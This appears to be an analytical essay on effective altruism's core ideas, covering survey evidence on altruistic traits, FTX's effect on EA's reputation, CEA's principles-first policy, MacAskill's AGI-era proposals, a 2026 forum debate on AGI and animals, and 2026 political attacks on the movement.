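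The book *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* begins with a similar question, asking why EA is still niche when it can look like an obvious idea. Part of the answer may be that its components don't usually occur together. The psychologists who devised the measure of expansive altruism paired it with one of "effectiveness-focus", the willingness to choose the option that does more good even when it is emotionally unappealing. Each measure has six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The expansive altruism statements include one that suffering matters about equally whatever the species, and the effectiveness-focus statements include one that helping one person is less valuable than helping two to the same extent. Expansive altruism therefore roughly corresponds to radical empathy, and effectiveness-focus to scope sensitivity.

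The researchers tested 534 Americans recruited through an online work platform, 96 New York University students and 226 effective altruists. Among the online workers, caring about distant strangers only weakly predicted wanting to help as many of them as possible (the correlation was 0.23).

| Average score on both traits | Online workers | NYU students | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 49% | 39% | 95% |
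| 5 or more | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| 6 or more | 3% | 2% | 33% |

Wildeford's claim that the combination is rare holds up fairly well, at least at the stricter cutoffs, but his claim that he rarely meets people with even one of the ideas does not. The online workers averaged 4.4 on each trait, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If the scores follow a normal curve, about 29 percent of people reach 5 on a given trait. Since 14 percent reach it on both, about 44 percent (29 + 29 − 14) reach it on at least one. With a cutoff of 6, the same calculation gives roughly one person in nine, which is uncommon. But most of the effective altruists don't reach 6 on both traits either, which supports Madan's picture of a spectrum.

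These percentages probably overstate people's commitment to the ideas. Saying you would change careers to help people in need is easier than doing it, and people tend to agree with positively worded statements. The researchers also picked statements partly because agreement with them predicted interest in EA. One researcher thought the 6 percent figure for students was closer to the share of people who might become highly engaged in EA, but probably still too high. Wildeford may have meant people who act on these ideas, who are surely rarer than people who endorse them in a questionnaire.

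Neither trait covers scout mindset. The closest standard measure is actively open-minded thinking, which measures how much people believe in changing their minds when the evidence goes against them. Law and colleagues found no significant difference on it between effective altruists, organ donors and the public, but with groups of this size the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*, reported on a study of people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise popular in EA to donate at least a tenth of one's income. They were more open-minded than a comparison group from the same countries.

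Both results depend on what people say about themselves, and people who defend their existing beliefs may sincerely think they have a scout mindset. The effective altruists in the study by Law and colleagues did do better than the public on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, but solving puzzles is different from giving up a favourite cause. This is weak evidence for Wildeford's claim that scout mindset is "abundant" in EA. The study also found that more open-minded effective altruists tended to donate and volunteer less. The researchers suggest that careful thinkers may worry more about what else they could do with the money.

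The surveys can't show whether EA creates these traits or attracts people who already have them, though there is some evidence of attraction. When 259 of the online workers read a short summary of EA, those who scored higher on the traits tended to agree with it more, with correlations of 0.32 for expansive altruism and 0.49 for effectiveness-focus. To show that EA also cultivates the traits, someone would have to test newcomers when they join and again a year or so later. One reader of the research suggested this, and the researchers agreed it would be informative.

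### What FTX did to EA's name

Most of the evidence on EA's reputation comes from Wildeford's organisation, Rethink Priorities, which had an interest in EA's survival but published many unwelcome results.

Rethink Priorities and CEA surveyed 1,312 community members in December 2022. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that members' satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the crisis. 58 percent agreed that the crisis had given them concerns about organisations such as CEA, 55 percent about the community and its norms, and 48 percent about the leaders of those organisations. Only 25 percent agreed that it had given them concerns about EA's principles or philosophy, while 66 percent disagreed.

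So when Wildeford separated the ideas from the movement's troubles three months later, he was saying what most members already thought. The result is only partly reassuring for him. People who had lost faith in the principles may have left before they could be surveyed, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged. Members had also lost more confidence in the community, which he most wanted to preserve, than in the ideas.

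Members disagreed about how bad the damage was. In *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (June 2023), West collected the available surveys and concluded that the crash hadn't affected feelings towards EA very much overall. Sarah Levin replied that a half-point drop in satisfaction was big, because such scores are usually between 7 and 9.5, since people who would give their community a 3 don't stay to answer its surveys. Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities then looked at the 951 people who had rated their satisfaction both before and after the crisis. The results supported Levin's view of the members, as satisfaction had fallen for 43 percent of them, stayed the same for 53 percent and risen for 4 percent.

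Satisfaction had not recovered a year later. In the survey of 398 members around the turn of 2024, 31 percent had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas, and about 6 percent had permanently stopped promoting either. The first group had adopted roughly the position Wildeford said he could accept for himself.

Outsiders had mostly not connected EA with FTX. West reported that of 233 students who had encountered EA, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. A commenter called Jason objected that both questions would miss some people whose opinion of EA had fallen, and that it would have been better to ask directly about negative opinions. Vaidehi Agarwalla asked whether anyone had studied, or planned to study, the groups EA hoped to recruit from, such as machine learning researchers and the Bay Area technology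 scene. She guessed that these groups could view EA much more negatively than members or the general public did. West knew of no plans for such a study.

Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. After asking people to explain EA, the researchers estimated that only 1 to 2 percent of adults knew what it was. Of those, 65 to 70 percent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent negatively. Among people who could explain EA clearly, those who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not. This is consistent with lasting damage from FTX but doesn't prove it, because people who follow the news closely may also have come across other criticisms of EA.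 The comparison also relies on few people, since 1 percent of the sample is about 56.

Most Americans therefore had no opinion of EA that FTX could have damaged. When Rethink Priorities gave people who didn't know EA a short description of it, 57 percent responded positively and 7 percent negatively.

### Would another label do better?

Rethink Priorities also ran pilot studies of the labels that members had been arguing about. In one, about 2,100 Americans rated terms such as "effective altruism", "global catastrophic risk reduction" and "longtermism". A third saw only the term, a third only a description and a third both. People liked most of the terms much less when shown them without a description, mainly because more people gave neutral answers. McGuire was probably right that unexplained jargon doesn't win people over. "Longtermism" did badly in all three versions.

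In another pilot, about 1,200 British adults saw names and descriptions together. They liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction best, effective altruism, effective giving and climate action slightly less, and longtermism much less. This gives some support to people who wanted to promote single causes, but the advantage over "effective altruism" was small, and Rethink Priorities warned against relying much on the pilots because they could reliably detect only large differences. The pilots also measured how much the public liked each label, while Wildeford worried about what people learn once they join.

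Members' intuitions about labels don't seem very good. Before publishing, the researchers set up six questions on a prediction market, where users bet on the results. The users got four wrong. For example, they expected the British public to prefer "effective giving" to AI safety.

A third pilot, with about 1,400 Americans, bears more directly on radical empathy. Rethink Priorities described eight causes, each in a moderate and a more controversial way. Invertebrate welfare and the welfare of possible digital minds did poorly in both versions. A group that chose its public message by popularity would leave both out, much as Wildeford feared. But these two causes also received the largest share of neutral answers, so many people may never have thought about them.

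## From one person's post to the movement's stated policy, 2024 to 2026

Seventeen months after Wildeford posted his essay, CEA committed to much the same position. In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, Robinson (2024), CEA's new chief executive, wrote that EA is bigger than any one cause. CEA would continue to promote scope sensitivity, scout mindset, impartiality and recognition of tradeoffs, and let people use these four principles to choose causes.

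Three of these are Wildeford's, with impartiality in place of radical empathy. He had covered tradeoffs under scope sensitivity, where he wrote that resources are limited and the choices are hard. In a footnote to his post, Robinson cites Wildeford as having described EA in similar terms. This shows that the two men agreed, but not that the essay shaped the policy. CEA had published lists like this since 2017, and Robinson presented his approach as a continuation.

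In the same footnote, Robinson says he considers integrity extremely important but left it off his list of what characterises EA because he thinks many other communities would embrace it too. That is sensible in a description of the movement, but using the four principles to teach newcomers is risky because they don't include a rule against fraud.

### Robinson's case and its costs

Robinson's most vivid evidence is his own career. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but didn't succeed. Robinson thought the field was a delusion of privileged "tech bros" who found theoretical risks more exciting than poor people or caged animals. He then took a job at Open Philanthropy, working on global health and farm animals. He came to take AI seriously after many hours of talking with people in EA who disagreed with him about causes but shared his values. Many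 were vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. So EA's principles can draw someone to a cause after direct recruiting has failed. But this is only one person's experience, and Robinson acknowledges that other people are bored by the philosophy and excited by a particular cause.

He also argues that people who share principles can change direction when the world changes. In a 2019 survey of the movement, 42 percent of respondents favoured a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. This is better evidence of scout mindset than a questionnaire about open-mindedness, because these people gave up a favourite cause. But we don't know why they did, and some may have followed people they admired rather than the evidence.

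A mixed movement also lets people learn from one another. AI safety advocates have asked experienced animal campaigners how to approach regulation and get voluntary commitments from companies. Robinson doubts the two groups would have worked together without EA. He expects, as Wildeford had feared, that a community devoted only to AI safety would be much less able to deal with other problems, such as digital minds that can feel.

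Robinson thought critics were right about EA's lack of diversity, echo chambers and conflicts of interest. He also acknowledged that people in a connected movement suffer for one another's behaviour, so a scandal in AI safety can hurt animal activists, and critics may attack an AI researcher for not being vegan. He mentioned the danger of maximising that Karnofsky had described, and granted that if some causes are much more important than others, it may be better to work on them directly. He wouldn't claim that either approach was much better, and he wanted both to exist. But donors still have to divide their money between the two, and neither Robinson nor Wildeford says how.

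The principles leave open how to divide attention among causes, as CEA's own conferences show. At EA Global in 2023, 33 percent of main-stage content covered matters common to all causes. Of the rest, 64 percent was about existential risk, 21 percent about global health and development, and 15 percent about animal welfare. Existential risk therefore took up about 43 percent of all main-stage content (0.67 × 0.64) and animal welfare about 10 percent. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

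Funding explains part of the imbalance. Most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team that works mainly on risks from new technologies, and Robinson would probably have felt wrong spending it on a conference only about animals. A commenter called Jason compared CEA to a Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80 percent of its money from people interested only in cardiology, and he thought it should start by changing its name.

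Another commenter, Arepo, complained that the principles were the same ones CEA had stated for years and were too vague to predict what it would do. "Recognition of tradeoffs", for instance, sounded like something that would just happen. Arepo also suspected that scope sensitivity was already part of impartiality, but the two aren't quite the same. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between saving one stranger and saving ten impartially gives everyone an equal chance, but ignores the numbers. The charge of vagueness is fairer, because CEA could have swapped the conference shares of existential risk and animal welfare without breaking any of its four principles.

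Arepo particularly wanted CEA to add transparency. EA grew out of charity evaluators such as GiveWell, which can't recommend a charity that won't open itself to review. Arepo thought it hypocritical for the movement to demand openness without practising it. A defender of CEA replied that transparency isn't distinctive of EA and is complicated in fields where some findings are dangerous to publish. Robinson had left out integrity on similar grounds, and FTX lacked both integrity and transparency.

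### AI safety groups in place of EA groups

In October 2025, William MacAskill reported in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that students were turning from EA groups to AI safety groups. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert.) He recalled that in June 2022 Claire Zabel had advised recruiters to talk more about existential risk and AI and less about EA and longtermism. He thought this might have been good advice then, but that FTX's collapse and the AI boom had since pushed people too far in that direction.

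Some people in AI safety now saw EA as a legacy movement. They thought it had helped them recognise the importance of AI about ten years before everyone else, but that they no longer needed its tools for comparing causes because they had found the key problem of the age.

MacAskill thinks the search for the best causes is far from over. He wants EA to help make the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, including many problems that AI safety groups usually neglect. These include whether AI systems have welfare, what rights they should have, whether a small group could use AI to seize power, and who will govern space. Few programmes train people for this work, whereas a technical safety researcher can start at some employers on about a million dollars a year, including shares. MacAskill believes these problems particularly need people who are truth-seeking, scope-sensitive, broadly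 cosmopolitan and quick to change their minds, a list close to Wildeford's.

MacAskill's report therefore gives Wildeford's prediction some support, since few people were preparing to work on the interests of digital minds. But MacAskill gives no counts and admits that he doesn't know the details of local groups. He also praises BlueDot, which runs AI courses, for adding AI-enabled coups to a reading list. A single-cause course can evidently broaden without becoming an EA course, although he wanted BlueDot's to go much further.

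MacAskill also argued that the more urgent AI is, the less likely student recruits are to be ready in time to help with AI safety. If the typical member of a student group is 20 and needs three years before contributing, someone who joined in 2025 will start in 2028, possibly after the decisive moment. The rights of AI systems will still need attention after that moment. He took seriously the objection that student interest in AI safety is booming and that an EA group would miss the boom. His best guess was that universities should have both EA and AI safety groups where possible, with shared events.

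MacAskill agreed with CEA's principles-first approach but feared that people were using it as cover for the same old causes. He suggested that about half of EA's public debate online should concern the transition to AGI. That could crowd out animal welfare and global poverty too, though he keeps both on his list and wants members to decide for themselves. In a reply, NickLaing objected that EA shouldn't measure itself by new ideas alone. He pointed to GiveWell as an example of steady work, since it had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill answered that EA is about doing the most good, not just a lot of it, and that the right priorities were unlikely to stay the same after such a large change in the world.

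### Would good AI be good for animals?

Wildeford's best reason for keeping animal advocates and AI developers in one movement was his example of an AI that treats humans well but keeps factory farming going. Jakub Kraus questioned this example in a comment six days after *EA is three radical ideas I want to protect* appeared. He pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent system could improve cultured meat, which is grown from cells, or invent another way to make meat without factory farms. If such meat were cheaper and tasted as good, even an AI that didn't care about chickens might end chicken farming.

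Three years after Wildeford's post, the EA Forum held its *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) from 23 to 29 March and asked members to vote on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it’ll go well for animals". Tremlett (2026) opened the discussion in *AGI & Animals* and deliberately left "goes well" undefined.

Wildeford commented on 25 March that the statement could be read as causal or evidential. The causal reading is that whatever makes AGI go well for humans will also make it go well for animals. This reading worried him because he expected AGI to learn its values mainly by imitating people of about 2025 and not to "magically converge on my ideal philosophy". What happened to animals would then depend on how human morality developed. The evidential reading is only that if things have gone well for humans, for whatever reason, we should expect them to have gone well for animals. He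 was more hopeful about this one because he thought rapid growth and new technology would probably move society away from factory farming, especially if people lived in space or in digital form, though this was far from guaranteed. He hedged between the two readings and voted somewhere in the middle.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose cultured meat replaces farming in most futures that go well for humans. Then a future that goes well for humans would probably go well for chickens too, but nothing in the AI's values would protect them, and they would still suffer if farmed meat stayed cheaper. Wildeford kept his 2023 worry while accepting much of what Kraus said.

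Optimists mainly argued that a very advanced economy should find a more efficient way to make food, because an animal uses most of its feed to stay alive. Erich Grunewald thought meat was nearing its limits on cost and taste while alternatives could still improve a lot, so being kind to animals would one day require little sacrifice. *The future will be weirder than that* goes further and argues that no plausible future contains both transformative AI and factory farms, because AI that can replace human judgement everywhere will change society too radically for today's farms to survive.

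History supported the pessimists, since industrialisation made people far richer but also produced the factory farm. Adam Kruger first voted for slight agreement because he expected AGI to speed up cultured meat, but moved to slight disagreement after considering this record. Several others feared that AGI would lock in present human values before concern for animals had spread. Hannah McKay argued in one of the five posts picked out in the roundup *Best of* that cultured meat may not be a solved problem even with AGI. A commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* pointed out that people also farm animals for fur, research, pets and medical materials, so better food wouldn't end all animal farming.

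Many participants thought wild animals mattered most because most animals are wild. AGI might help them, or it might let humans spread ecosystems to other planets, along with their disease and starvation. Simon Eckerström Liedholm gave a 30 percent chance that AGI that went well for humans would go well for wild animals. A member called Jo thought human-friendly AGI would be good for animals in most scenarios but bad in expectation, because a small chance of spreading wild animals across planets outweighed everything else. The same expected value reasoning could suggest that a hostile AI would be better for animals than a friendly one, but Jo declined to act on it, citing uncertainty about the alternatives and about digital minds. Tristan Katz thought the chance of a good outcome was about 20 percent and called the whole thing a terrible gamble that nobody should take. Both were more willing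 than Bankman-Fried to set aside expected value reasoning.

After the final vote, Steven Rouk saw a small majority on the "disagree" side, with one cluster of members who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and few who mostly agreed. Forum users who choose to vote on animals don't represent AI developers well, but their doubts suggest that Wildeford's example still held after Kraus's objection. Whoever was right, Aidan Kankyoku thought there was a good case for work on how AI treats animals. He was 70 percent confident that things would go well for them, and thought the remaining risk easily justified the work.

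### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 the name became a political target. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that prominent figures in AI had called for slower development and that President Trump had dismissed fears of AI as a hoax. The US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, argued that EA-linked groups belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would handicap the United States. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

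A shared name made this easier. Officials who wanted to discredit caution about AI could attack a phrase that, as the survey in Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* had shown, few voters understood. The name also let critics use one cause to discredit another. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, quotes an internal White House memo that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families". People who work on AI risk may have no view about shrimp, but they share a label with people who do. Robinson had conceded this kind of drawback two years earlier.

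Avoiding the EA name gave little protection, however. Neither Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist, though many of the company's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Trump's allies attacked Dario Amodei all the same. Sacks's phrase would also fit an AI safety group with no ties to EA. Critics of the administration told Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, that the attacks were a distraction from growing public concern about AI. If so, officials would probably have found another villain if EA had not been available.

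The line about shrimp is also an attack on radical empathy. Anyone who openly extends concern to invertebrates can expect ridicule, whatever they call themselves. A new name would help only if the movement also stopped talking about shrimp, which would mean giving up part of what Wildeford wanted to protect.

Critics on the left had other complaints. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thought the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump objected to. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it to justify hoarding wealth. On the right, Atwell (2026), in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, wrote about the "human cost" of EA and of morality driven by AI. Renaming the movement would not address these objections, because they concern its ideas and its rich supporters.

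In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis criticized the movement by its own standard. He wrote that effective altruists talk of widening the circle of moral concern, but their money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, had recently hired Caroline Ellison despite her fraud conviction. The hire caused an understandable uproar and hurts the community's reputation for integrity. But GiveWell is evidence against Davis's charge as a description of where all the money goes. Singer reports that donors have sent $1.4 billion to effective charities through evaluators like GiveWell, enough to save an expected 340,000 lives.

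Singer also cites an October article in The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it. That would fit the earlier American surveys, but people who know a movement's tenets were often attracted by them, so their approval is weak evidence of what voters who know only the slogan think. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complained that a movement that had paid for bednets was now known for saying that AI will kill everyone, a view many of its members don't hold, even in AI safety. She thought too few of them were speaking up. By November some were trying to, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), while facing accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour.

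### Wildeford since the post

Wildeford has moved into AI policy and co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that grew out of Rethink Priorities. His essay never asked members to divide their working lives among causes, so this move is not necessarily the narrowing he warned against. In the March 2026 debate, Jim Buhler asked whether Wildeford's answer set aside wild animals, and he replied "No", which suggests that he had not forgotten animals.
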